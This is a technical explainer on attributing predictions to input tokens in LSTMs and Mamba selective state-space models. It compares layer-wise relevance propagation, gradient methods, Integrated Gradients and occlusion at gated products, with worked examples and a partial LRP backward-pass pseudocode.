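# Attributing Predictions to Tokens in LSTMs and Selective State-Space Models: Relevance Propagation and Gradients Through Gated Recurrences

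## Gated recurrences and what a relevance score means

Token attribution methods explain a single prediction of a trained neural network by giving each input token (a word, piece of a word or time step) a number for how much it contributed to the output, for or against. Many of these methods were developed on image classifiers, whose layers mostly compute weighted sums. Recurrent networks instead process a sequence one position at a time and carry a running state forward. The most successful of them also multiply two quantities that are both computed from the input: a signal and the gate that scales it. A sum divides naturally into its terms, but there is no similarly natural way to divide the 2 in 0.5 × 4 = 2 between the two factors, so an attribution method needs an extra rule at every gate.

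Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced the architecture of the same name, a language model without attention whose computation grows only linearly with the length of the text. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed the main attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for image classifiers in July 2015. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) extended it to LSTMs, and *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) extended it to Mamba. Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote all three LRP papers, so a good part of the evidence for the method comes from people who helped devise it.

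### One output, one number per token

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) sets out the attribution task, which has the same form throughout. The task starts with a fixed trained model, one input sequence x = (x_1, …, x_T) and one output score f_c(x). Each x_t is an embedding, a vector of D numbers that represents the token. The score is usually a logit, the raw value for class c before softmax turns the values for all classes into probabilities. In a language model, c can be any candidate for the next token.

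A practical reason to explain the logit rather than the probability is that probabilities saturate. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two inputs of 100 each that are added together and passed through a sigmoid. The paper's method credits each input with 100 when the target is the sum, but with only 0.25 when the target is the sigmoid's output.

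An attribution method first produces a number R_{t,d} for each coordinate d of each token t's embedding. The token's score is the sum of these numbers, R_t = Σ_d R_{t,d}. Summing makes the result readable, but large positive and negative values can cancel.

The sign of a relevance score is relative to the chosen class. In 2017, Arras and colleagues applied LRP to the sentence "a worthy entry into a very difficult genre" with "very positive" as the target class, and obtained a positive score for "worthy" and a negative one for "difficult". Their LSTM classified only 46.3% of full sentences correctly on the five-class task, so an accurate explanation of its prediction would more often than not explain a mistake. A score that looks wrong to a human may therefore still describe the network accurately.

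### The LSTM

An LSTM keeps two vectors from step to step: a cell state c_t, which serves as memory, and an output y_t, which goes on to the rest of the network. In the notation of Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, with the usual tanh filled in, one step consists of six equations:

```
z_t = tanh(W_z x_t + U_z y_{t-1} + b_z)     cell input
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i y_{t-1} + b_i)        input gate
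f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f y_{t-1} + b_f)        forget gate
c_t = i_t ⊙ z_t + f_t ⊙ c_{t-1}             cell state
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o y_{t-1} + b_o)        output gate
y_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                       cell output
```

Each W and U is a weight matrix, each b is a bias vector, σ is the logistic sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The cell input z_t is new content that may go into memory. The input gate sets how much of it goes in, the forget gate sets how much of the old memory stays, and the output gate sets how much of the memory reaches the output. For example, if one coordinate has old state 2.0, forget gate 0.9, input gate 0.5 and cell input 0.6, its new state is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.1. With an output gate of 0.8, the output is 0.8 × tanh(2.1), or about 0.78.

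All three gates depend on the current token and, through y_{t-1}, on every earlier one. A token can therefore affect the output in two ways. It can add its own content to the cell through z_t, or it can change a gate's value and so change what happens to content from other tokens. For example, a word might add almost nothing to the cell but close the forget gate, erasing most of the content stored from earlier words.

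### The selective scan and the Mamba block

Mamba belongs to the structured state-space models, whose recurrence is linear in the state. Each channel (one coordinate of the layer's input) has its own state h_t of N numbers, and one step is

```
h_t = Ā_t h_{t-1} + B̄_t x_t
y_t = C_t h_t
```

where x_t is that channel's value at position t. In earlier models of this family the coefficients were the same at every position. Gu and Dao made them depend on the token, which is what "selective" refers to:

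```
B_t = Linear(x_t)     C_t = Linear(x_t)     Δ_t = softplus(Linear(x_t))
Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A)
B̄_t = (Δ_t A)^{-1} (exp(Δ_t A) − I) · Δ_t B_t
```

In the first of these lines, x_t is the whole vector across channels. Softplus, log(1 + e^u), is a smooth function that keeps the step size Δ_t positive. The matrix A is a learned parameter that is the same for all tokens. It is diagonal, so the N numbers in a state do not mix. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) uses the shorter form B̄_t = Δ_t B_t, which is close to the longer one when Δ_t A is small. The selection parameters are Δ, B and C, which depend on the input.

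Starting from an empty state and substituting each step into the next, Ali and colleagues write the output as a sum over all positions up to t:

```
y_t = Σ_{j ≤ t} C_t (Ā_t Ā_{t-1} ··· Ā_{j+1}) B̄_j x_j
```

The weights in this sum also come from the input, unlike those in the weighted sums that attribution methods handle easily. The term for token 3 in the output at position 10 carries the content of token 3 but depends on eight tokens: x_3 and B̄_3 come from token 3, the decay factors Ā_4 to Ā_10 come from tokens 4 to 10, and C_10 comes from token 10.

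Gu and Dao prove that with a state of size one, A = −1 and B = 1, the scan becomes a gated recurrence like an LSTM's, h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, with g_t = σ(Linear(x_t)). The step size Δ_t acts as both the input gate and the forget gate. A large Δ_t clears the old state and admits the current input, while a Δ_t near zero keeps the old state and ignores the current input. Unlike an LSTM's gates, the scan's coefficients depend on the layer's current input but not on its previous state. Once these coefficients are fixed, the scan is a linear map from inputs to outputs.

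The scan sits inside a larger block. For a block input v the order of operations is

```
x   = SiLU(Conv1D(Linear(v)))      main branch
g   = SiLU(Linear(v))              gate branch
y   = SelectiveScan(x)
out = Linear(y ⊙ g)                output projection
```

The convolution mixes each position with its recent neighbours, and SiLU(a) = a · σ(a) is the activation function. A residual connection adds v back to the result, a normalisation layer rescales it, and a full model stacks many such blocks. From the second block on, the input vector at a position already contains information from earlier tokens.

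An attribution method has to deal with the following products of two input-dependent quantities.

| Place | Product | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, writing to the cell | i_t ⊙ z_t | i_t | z_t |
| LSTM, keeping the old state | f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} | f_t | c_{t-1} |
| LSTM, reading out | o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) | o_t | tanh(c_t) |
| Mamba, every SiLU | a · σ(a) | σ(a) | a |
| Mamba, forming B̄_t | Δ_t B_t | both factors steer | none |
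| Scan, writing to the state | B̄_t x_t | B̄_t | x_t |
| Scan, keeping the old state | Ā_t h_{t-1} | Ā_t | h_{t-1} |
| Scan, reading out | C_t h_t | C_t | h_t |
| Mamba, end of the block | y ⊙ g | g | y |

Normalisation layers add a milder case, since they divide by a scale that they compute from the same input.

Every attribution method for these networks requires a decision about whether a gate deserves credit for what it lets through. The decision matters at least in Mamba, where the gates have a large effect on performance. Gu and Dao trained models on selective copying, where the network must reproduce certain tokens and skip the filler scattered randomly between them. A Mamba block with fixed scan coefficients reached 56.4% accuracy, and the same block with input-dependent coefficients reached 99.8%. Both versions had the multiplicative gate at the end of the block, so the gain came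 from the selection parameters. This is some reason to think that the coefficients carry information about the prediction, but it doesn't establish which token should get the credit when a coefficient changes.

### Four basic ways to score a token

Occlusion, the most literal method, sets one token's embedding to zero, runs the network again and records the drop in the output: R_t = f_c(x) − f_c(x with x_t = 0). It needs one extra forward pass per token, which takes a lot of computation for long texts, and the scores need not sum to any particular value.

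Gradient×Input replaces those passes with one derivative per coordinate, R_i = x_i · ∂f_c/∂x_i, where i runs over all coordinates of all embeddings. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the gradient. One forward and one backward pass give all the scores. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the result as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input went to zero, which approximates occlusion with less computation.

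Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input:

```
R_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα
```

For text, the baseline can be the zero embedding. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They report that the method takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network. Their one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, shows why the method averages gradients. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2, Gradient×Input therefore gives a score of 0, whereas Integrated Gradients and occlusion, with zero as the baseline, both give 1.

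Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Gradient×Input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients are closely related when the baseline is zero. Each multiplies the input by a derivative. Gradient×Input uses the derivative at the actual input. Occlusion of a single coordinate in effect uses the average derivative as that coordinate alone moves from zero to its actual value, while Integrated Gradients uses the average as all coordinates move together. The three methods agree exactly on a linear function without a constant term.

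LRP assigns the output value itself as relevance to the output neuron, sets the relevance of every other output neuron to zero, and propagates relevance back layer by layer to the embeddings. Each kind of layer has its own rule for dividing the relevance it receives among the neurons below. The whole procedure takes one forward and one backward pass. The scores depend on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs on every input can therefore receive different LRP scores. This objection has some force for gated networks, because the same function can often be written with its products arranged differently. A defender can reply that the goal is to explain the inner workings of this particular network.

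### The epsilon rule and conservation

For a linear layer the standard choice is the epsilon rule. Let neuron j above receive s_j = Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j from the activations a_i below. Then

```
R_i = Σ_j  a_i w_ij / (s_j + ε · sign(s_j)) · R_j
```

Each lower neuron receives a share of R_j in proportion to its contribution to the sum. For example, inputs of 2 and 1 with weights 1 and −0.5 and no bias contribute 2 and −0.5, so the output is 1.5. If this is the final output, its relevance is also 1.5. With ε at zero, the first input receives (2/1.5) × 1.5 = 2 and the second receives (−0.5/1.5) × 1.5 = −0.5. The first input's score exceeds the whole output because the second input's contribution is negative.

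The two scores sum to 1.5, the amount of relevance that came in. This property is called conservation, and it means that the relevance entering a layer from above equals the relevance leaving it below. Bach and colleagues made it the defining constraint of LRP. If it holds at every layer, the token scores sum to f_c(x), so one can read each score as a share of the output.

Even networks without gates can lose relevance, usually because of biases. Adding a bias of 0.5 to the example raises the output to 2, but the inputs still receive 2 and −0.5. The remaining 0.5 goes to the bias, which has no inputs to pass it to. A negative bias instead makes the inputs' scores sum to more than the output. With a bias of −1, the output is 0.5 but the scores still sum to 1.5. In their 2017 paper, Arras and colleagues also tried dividing the bias's share equally among the inputs, which would give 2.25 and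 −0.25 for the bias of 0.5. This restores the total but credits the inputs with the bias's contribution, and by default they leave that share with the bias.

The stabiliser ε also absorbs some of the relevance. It is needed because s_j can be close to zero when large contributions cancel. Suppose the contributions are 2 and −1.99, so that s_j = 0.01, and relevance of 1 arrives from above. Without ε, the shares are 200 and −199. With ε = 0.001, the value that Arras and colleagues used, they shrink only to about 182 and −181, and 9% of the relevance is lost. In the first example, the same ε absorbs less than 0.1% of the relevance. A larger ε suppresses weak and contradictory contributions more strongly, and as ε approaches infinity, it absorbs all the relevance.

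Conservation by itself is a weak test. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that divides relevance by the absolute size of the contributions. In the first example, it would give the inputs 1.2 and 0.3. The total is still 1.5, but the second input, which lowered the output, now has a positive score. At a product, relevance is conserved whether the signal gets all of it, the gate gets all of it, or each gets half. A violation of conservation indicates a bookkeeping error, but satisfying conservation doesn't determine how much relevance a gate should get.

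### Running LRP as a modified gradient

Implementing LRP neuron by neuron requires special code for every layer, but a modified gradient computation can avoid this. Ancona and colleagues prove that, in networks without multiplicative units, the epsilon rule gives the same scores as Gradient×Input if the backward pass replaces the derivative φ′(s) at each nonlinearity with the ratio of output to input, φ(s)/s. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes this gradient formulation as the simpler and more general way to implement LRP.

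The change is to rewrite tanh(s) as s · [tanh(s)/s] and treat the bracketed factor as a constant. The forward pass gives the same value as before, but in the backward pass no derivative flows through the bracket. At s = 2, tanh(s) is 0.964 but its derivative is only 0.071, so plain Gradient×Input assigns s a relevance of 2 × 0.071 = 0.14. With the bracket held constant, the derivative is 0.482, and multiplying by 2 gives the full 0.964. Similarly, holding the gate g constant in the product y = g · s assigns all the relevance to s. In PyTorch, this is done by calling `.detach()`, which is why the papers call it "detaching". Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compute MambaLRP this way, as Gradient×Input on a Mamba model with certain quantities detached.

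In one class of networks no modification is necessary. Shrikumar and colleagues show this by following relevance through two successive linear layers, from neuron k at the top through j to i:

```
R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / a_j) · (a_j w_jk / a_k) · R_k
```

The intermediate activation a_j cancels, and so does a_k, because R_k equals a_k at the top. This leaves a_i Σ_j w_ij w_jk, the activation times the gradient. The result also holds with ReLUs, because a ReLU's derivative and output-to-input ratio are both 1 where it is active and both 0 where it is inactive. Max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, behaves the same way. Plain Gradient×Input therefore equals LRP with the basic rule in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLU or max-pooling, provided there are no products, ε is zero and the denominators include the biases.

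Gated recurrences fall outside this class for two reasons. First, their gates use sigmoids and Mamba's step size uses softplus, and neither function is zero at zero. For such a function φ, the ratio φ(s)/s grows without limit as s approaches zero. A sigmoid at s = 0.01 has the value 0.5025, so the ratio is about 50, although the derivative is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful scores in networks with sigmoid or softplus activations, and suspected that this ratio was the cause. Any rule that assigns relevance to a gate must propagate it through such a function to reach the tokens. Second, gated recurrences multiply signals by gates. For y = g · s, Gradient×Input assigns the full value g · s to both the gate and the signal, so together they receive twice the relevance of y.

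## Why plain gradients and Integrated Gradients mislead in a gated recurrence

The double counting at a product already appears in a recurrence with two tokens, which is small enough to work out by hand. Let each token be a single number x_t, and let the state follow

```
h_t = (1 − x_t) h_{t-1} + x_t,    h_0 = 0
```

Each token adds its own value to the state, and 1 − x_t acts as a forget gate on the previous state. With x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0.8, the first state is 1. The second token keeps 20% of it and adds 0.8, so the output is h_2 = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. Expanding (1 − x_2)x_1 + x_2 gives h_2 = x_1 + x_2 − x_1 x_2.

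The derivatives of h_2 are 1 − x_2 = 0.2 for the first token and 1 − x_1 = 0 for the second. Multiplying them by the inputs gives the Gradient×Input scores. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline averages the derivatives along the path, which are 1 − 0.8α and 1 − α at a fraction α of the way. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, and multiplying them by the inputs gives scores of 0.6 and 0.4. Under occlusion, removing the first token lowers the output to 0.8, while removing the second leaves it at 1.0.

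| Method | Score of x_1 = 1 | Score of x_2 = 0.8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The methods agree that the terms x_1 and x_2 are worth 1 and 0.8 to their own tokens. They disagree about the product term, −x_1 x_2 = −0.8. Gradient×Input and occlusion charge the full −0.8 to both tokens, and Integrated Gradients charges half of it to each. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, write out the general case. If the factors of y = ab move from reference values a⁰ and b⁰ by Δa and Δb, then

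```
Δy = b⁰ Δa + a⁰ Δb + Δa Δb
```

In each of the first two terms, only one factor changes. The last term exists only because both factors changed, and arithmetic alone does not determine how to divide it between them. Kakati and Puhan split it equally, as Integrated Gradients does for a single product, and point out that this is also the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for sharing a joint gain.

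The three methods measure different things. Gradient×Input measures the effect of a small proportional change to a token at the actual input. Occlusion measures how much the output would fall if one token were zero and the other stayed the same. Integrated Gradients takes the output's whole rise from 0 to 1.0 as both tokens grow from zero together, and divides it between them. Occlusion correctly gives the second token zero, because the first token alone would bring the state to 1. The second token still had a part in the output, since it wrote 0.8 of the final state.

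Swapping the two tokens leaves h_2 unchanged, so all three methods give the value 1 the same score in either position. The order still matters inside the network, because the later token erases most of what the earlier one wrote. Sundararajan and colleagues want scores to depend only on a network's outputs, but such scores cannot show which token's content the network overwrote.

### How products inflate the sum

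Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions gives the general reason for the miscount. A function is homogeneous of degree k if scaling every input by λ scales the output by λ^k. Differentiating f(λx) = λ^k f(x) with respect to λ and setting λ = 1 gives

```
Σ_i x_i ∂f/∂x_i = k · f(x)
```

The left side is the sum of the Gradient×Input scores. For a linear function (k = 1), this sum equals the output. For a product of two linear factors (k = 2), it is twice the output. In the two-token example, the linear part, 1.8, counts once and the product part, −0.8, counts twice, so the scores sum to 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2.

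Mamba's selective scan has a higher degree. With the step sizes held fixed and no biases, C_t and B_j are linear in the scan's input and both multiply x_j, so every term is cubic and the scores at the scan's input sum to three times its output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues derive a further doubling from the gate at the end of the block. In a real model these factors don't apply equally to all tokens, because influence through the residual connection counts once and influence through the gated branch counts several times. Tokens that act mainly through gates therefore get scores that are too large relative to the others, which can change the ranking of tokens in a way that a common factor would not.

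Sigmoid gates have no fixed degree. If the gate is σ(s) and s is linear in the inputs, the gate's inputs together receive s(1 − σ(s)) times the product. This share is 0.24 times the product at s = 2 and −1.76 times the product at s = −2. Adding the signal's own share of 1 in the second case gives a total of −0.76, so a nearly closed gate can reverse the sign of the total passed back through the product.

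Comparing the sum of the scores with the output over many inputs can reveal the miscount. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this for Mamba-130M on film reviews and for Vim-S, a vision model built from Mamba blocks, and found that Gradient×Input sums were far from the output. Biases also produce a mismatch, so a cleaner test looks at a single product, where the relevance of the two factors should add up to the product's relevance.

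### Decay over time, and whether the model has really forgotten

The derivative of the output with respect to an early token contains a factor for every later step. Along the direct path through an LSTM's cell state, these factors are the forget gates, and in the selective scan they are the Ā_t. A forget gate of 0.9 leaves 0.5% of the derivative after 50 steps, while one of 0.99 leaves 61%. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras et al.) notes that an LSTM gives all its inputs equal credit during training only if the forget gate is one or close to one.

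Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, call the effect on explanations vanishing saliency. Saliency here is the absolute value of the gradient, not multiplied by the input. Their derivation drops the terms that pass through the recurrent weights, which vanish if the largest eigenvalue of those weights is below 1. The decay then depends mainly on the forget gates. Their final formula also multiplies by the output gate and the slope of the tanh at every step. Along the cell state these factors apply only once, at the end, so the formula exaggerates the decay.

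For the experiments, they generated sequences of Gaussian noise with 100 time steps and 100 features per step. They added 1 to a block of features for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so the position of the evidence was known. Each network classified the sequence after the last step. They scored the saliency map by weighted Jaccard similarity, which is 1 if the map matches the absolute values of the input exactly and 0 if the two do not overlap. As a remedy, they proposed input-cell attention, which feeds the LSTM an attention-weighted summary of all inputs so far at each step. This gives the gradient a short path back to early steps.

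| Position of the evidence | LSTM accuracy | LSTM saliency match | Match with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

Interpreting the zeros requires the accuracy column. With evidence in the first 30 steps, the LSTM performed at about chance, so it had not learned the task, and a saliency map that ignores those steps may be accurate. With evidence in the middle, the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time, and only steps 30 to 70 contained information about the class, so a match of 0.000 there is a failure of the method. One likely explanation is that the network had settled into one of two states by the end. The evidence would have determined which state, but a small change to the evidence would no longer have altered it, so the derivative was close to zero.

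However, the similarity measure is crude. An LSTM that took the maximum over its hidden states was at least 99.9% accurate, but it scored only 0.001 or 0.002 on this measure wherever the evidence was. Decay over time can't explain a match that is equally poor at every position.

A second experiment by Ismail and colleagues gives better evidence because it tests the same network in two ways. They trained LSTMs to tell from brain scans which task a person was performing. Removing the 10% of features with the highest LSTM saliency lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the features that the input-cell attention model marked as salient lowered the standard LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the standard LSTM was evidently using features that its gradients ranked too low. In a version where a rest period followed the task, more than 70% of the LSTM's top features came from the rest period, although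 models trained on rest data alone performed at chance. Input-cell attention doesn't improve the explanation of an existing LSTM, though, because it replaces the LSTM with a different network.

For selective state-space models, recent theorems bound the decay. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that in one layer the derivative of output t with respect to an earlier input s shrinks at least exponentially with the distance:

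```
|∂y_t/∂x_s| = O(exp(−κ(t − s))),    κ of order log(1/A_max)
```

A_max is the largest decay factor in the layer, and the theorem requires all the factors to lie strictly between 0 and 1. In Mamba models of several sizes, the measured logarithm of the derivative fell linearly with distance, both before and during training. But if just one channel can hold its state with a factor of 0.999, κ is about 0.001 and the bound allows memory to last for a thousand steps.

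Horbatko (2026), in *Sessa*, gives a bound that depends on the actual input. For a single Mamba block,

```
‖∂y_t/∂x_τ‖ ≤ C · exp(−λ Σ_{r=τ+1}^{t} Δ_r)
```

where λ is a lower limit on the decay rates and C is a constant. The derivative here includes the effect of the token on the selection parameters. With λ = 1, fifty steps of size 0.1 shrink the exponential to 0.7%, but fifty steps of size 0.001 leave 95%. Decay with distance is therefore not automatic. It follows only if the model cannot keep its step sizes near zero over the stretch in between. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that repeated or periodic inputs can bias the step size towards faster forgetting, so the rate may differ between two texts of the same length.

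In a single scan this decay is real forgetting, because the product of Ā factors that shrinks the derivative also shrinks the token's content in the state. Wang and colleagues confirmed the loss in trained models without using gradients. They classified CIFAR-10 images fed in as sequences of 1,024 pixels, with the classifier reading the state after the last pixel. Adding noise to the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 65.8%. A transformer lost more accuracy from noise at the beginning than at the end. In a retrieval test on long documents, Mamba-Codestral-7B found a planted statement more reliably near the end of the text, while the retrieval accuracy of Mistral-7B, a transformer, was stable across positions.

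These bounds concern one layer, and a deep model can behave differently. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, found that in Falcon-Mamba-7B the concentration on the first token grows with depth and dominates the later layers. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions such as the same step size for every channel, that later tokens' representations converge towards the first token's representation or its opposite. Mamba's architecture therefore does not guarantee a high score on the last few tokens.

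Replacing the early tokens and rerunning the model can help separate forgetting from an artefact. If the output changes substantially even though their scores were near zero, the scores are wrong. If the output stays the same, the model may have forgotten those tokens, but they may also be redundant, as the second token was in the opening example. Testing the model on examples where only the early tokens determine the answer distinguishes these cases. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) tests memory more directly by trying to reconstruct the input from the hidden state.

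### Saturated gates and noisy gradients

A sigmoid gate's slope is close to zero when the gate is almost fully open or closed. At s = 6 the gate's value is 0.9975 and its slope is 0.0025. By the formula above, Gradient×Input gives the tokens that hold this gate open only 1.5% of the product's value. If those tokens were zero, s would be zero, the gate would drop to 0.5, and about half of the product would disappear. The tokens that hold a gate most firmly open or closed can therefore get the smallest scores. This effect doesn't depend on distance, so it can happen even to the most recent token.

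Deep stacks also make gradients unstable. A derivative that passes through 50 gates is a product of 50 factors, and raising each factor by 1% raises the product by 64%. Replacing a word with a close synonym may reorder the scores while barely changing the prediction. *X-VMamba* (2025), which studies state-space vision models, lists noise and saturation among the weaknesses of gradient methods.

SmoothGrad (Smilkov et al., 2017) is the usual treatment for noisy gradients. It averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. This removes fluctuations but not systematic error. In the two-token example, the first derivative is 1 − x_2, so zero-mean noise averages out and SmoothGrad returns 0.2 and 0, the same scores as Gradient×Input. SmoothGrad can reduce saturation only if the noise is large enough to push the gates back to the steep part of the sigmoid. Noise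 that large turns the embeddings into vectors that correspond to no word and disturbs every other gate.

The results on Mamba fit this account. On four text datasets, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that SmoothGrad ranked tokens better than Gradient×Input for the 130-million-parameter model, but worse than both Gradient×Input and a random ordering for the two larger models. A purely noisy ranking should do about as well as a random one, so a ranking that does worse than random contains a consistent error. SmoothGrad may have exposed that error by averaging away the noise.

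One can tell noisy gradients from a saturated gate by adding slight noise to the embeddings and recomputing the scores. If the gradients are noisy, the token ranking changes each time, although the output barely changes. If a gate is saturated, the scores stay near zero, but forcing the gate to another value changes the output.

### What Integrated Gradients gets right and wrong

Integrated Gradients corrects the sum. At each point α on the path from zero, a term of degree k contributes k·α^{k−1} times its full value, and these contributions average to exactly that value for any k. The method can also detect effects that saturation hides from the plain gradient, because the path starts where gates are less extreme. However, the inputs along the path cause problems.

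Extending the opening example to 50 tokens, each equal to 0.1, shows this. The output is 1 − 0.9^50, or 0.995. Gradient×Input gives each token 0.0006, a total of only 0.029. Integrated Gradients gives each token 0.02, and the total is correct. But 93% of every score comes from the first half of the path, where the token values and the fraction the forget gates erase at each step are less than half what they are in the real sequence. The scores therefore mostly reflect how the network behaves when it forgets very little.

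*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) raises two objections of this kind for time series. Scaling all points down together produces inputs unlike any in the training data, where the model's gradients may mean little. It also preserves the relations between time steps, so the path never tests how the output changes when a pattern breaks. Both objections apply to text, since halving the length of every embedding doesn't produce a real sentence. There is also some older evidence that Integrated Gradients performs poorly in practice. Arras and colleagues left it out of their 2019 comparison because two earlier studies of recurrent networks had found it inferior, one to contextual decomposition, which splits the LSTM's forward pass, and the other to LRP.

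The scores also depend on the baseline. If the opening example starts from 0.5 for both tokens instead of zero, the scores are 0.175 and 0.075. They sum to the new difference of 0.25, but the first token's share rises from 60% to 70%. If the baseline is 1 for the first token and 0 for the second, both scores are zero. All of these baselines are valid, but each gives a different comparison. For text, a common alternative to the zero vector is the embedding of the padding token. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that an untrained padding embedding may happen to lie close to a real word, and found that Integrated Gradients improved greatly with the embedding of the mask token, which some models learn as a stand-in for any word. Left-to-right language models such as GPT-2 have no mask token, and Mamba language models are also left-to-right.

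Finally, a computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. In the 50-token example, ten steps, each using the gradient at the end of its interval, give a total of 0.77 rather than 0.995, because the derivative falls so steeply at the start. Normalisation can make this error worse. As Nguyen and colleagues note, practical Mamba models normalise each token's vector, which removes its length. If this happens before the first block, shrinking an embedding changes almost nothing in that block until the embedding is very short, and evenly spaced steps can miss the sudden change that follows.

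Step error is easy to detect because the scores no longer sum to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Enguehard tested BERT, a transformer, on film reviews and measured a gap of 0.304 with 50 steps and 0.055 with 250, but the extra steps barely improved the ranking of words. A correct sum rules out a numerical error, but the path or baseline can still be bad. Checking for those problems requires changing the baseline to see whether the ranking changes, and comparing the gate values along the path with those on ordinary inputs.

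### Repairs for text and sequences

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight-line path with a series of word embeddings, to keep the path among real words. Enguehard later compared this method with ordinary Integrated Gradients on three transformers and three sentiment datasets, using the mask baseline for both. Ordinary Integrated Gradients did better in all nine combinations, judged by how far the prediction fell after masking the top 20% of words.

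Enguehard's own method moves one word at a time from the mask embedding to its actual value and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. This avoids sentences in which every word is partway between the two. Before the final normalisation, a word's total is exactly the drop in output when the mask replaces that word. For whole words, the method therefore gives the same result as occlusion with a mask baseline, and the integral only distributes the drop among the coordinates of the embedding. In the two-token example with a zero baseline, it would again give 0.2 and 0. The method beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on most of the measures, but its scores no longer sum to one overall difference, and computing a path for every word takes a lot of computation on long texts. Enguehard tested it only on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, none of which is recurrent.

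Jang and colleagues tested their repair, TIMING, mostly on a single-layer gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM with fewer gates. TIMING keeps randomly chosen segments of the sequence at their actual values while scaling the rest up from zero, and averages over many choices of segments. The intermediate inputs stay closer to real data, and some of them break the relations between time steps. To evaluate the scores, they removed points one at a time, highest absolute score first, and added up the resulting changes in the predicted probabilities. On predicting deaths in intensive care, the total after 50 points was 0.366 for TIMING and 0.342 for Integrated Gradients, each with a standard error of 0.021. The gain was much larger on one industrial dataset, where removing 10% of the points gave 1.578 against 0.752, and negligible on another, at 0.409 against 0.405. The measure comes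 from the same paper as the method, and it replaces removed points with zeros or averages, which can also produce unnatural inputs.

TIMING's scores no longer add up to the correct total. If it kept the other token fixed half the time in the opening example, its scores would be 0.4 and 0.2, halfway between those of occlusion and Integrated Gradients, and would total 0.6. The GRU results are for time series rather than text, and none of the three repairs was tested on Mamba in the paper that introduced it.

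## Propagating relevance through an LSTM step by step

LRP avoids the double counting by applying a fixed rule at every product, so that the two factors together receive only the product's relevance. Arras and colleagues introduced the simplest rule, signal-take-all, in their 2017 paper on sentiment analysis. It gives the signal all the relevance and the gate none, which reduces the backward pass through an LSTM to a short loop. The alternative rules differ only in how they handle the products.

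### The backward pass

An implementation first runs the network forwards and stores the gates, cell inputs, cell states and outputs of every step. It also stores the sum inside the tanh of the cell input, u_t = W_z x_t + U_z y_{t-1} + b_z. The last output y_T feeds a linear layer with weights v and bias b, which gives the logit f_c = v · y_T + b. Relevance then goes backwards as follows, with coordinate-wise divisions and the stabiliser left out for readability:

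```
R(y_T) = (v ⊙ y_T / f_c) · f_c                          output layer
K_T = 0

for t = T, T−1, …, 1:
  1  R(c_t)       = R(y_t) + K_t                        output gate, tanh
  2  R(z_t)       = (i_t ⊙ z_t / c_t) ⊙ R(c_t)          new content
  3  K_{t-1}      = (f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} / c_t) ⊙ R(c_t)      old state
  4  R(x_t)_d     = Σ_j (W_z)_jd x_{t,d} / u_{t,j} · R(z_t)_j
  5  R(y_{t-1})_k = Σ_j (U_z)_jk y_{t-1,k} / u_{t,j} · R(z_t)_j
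```

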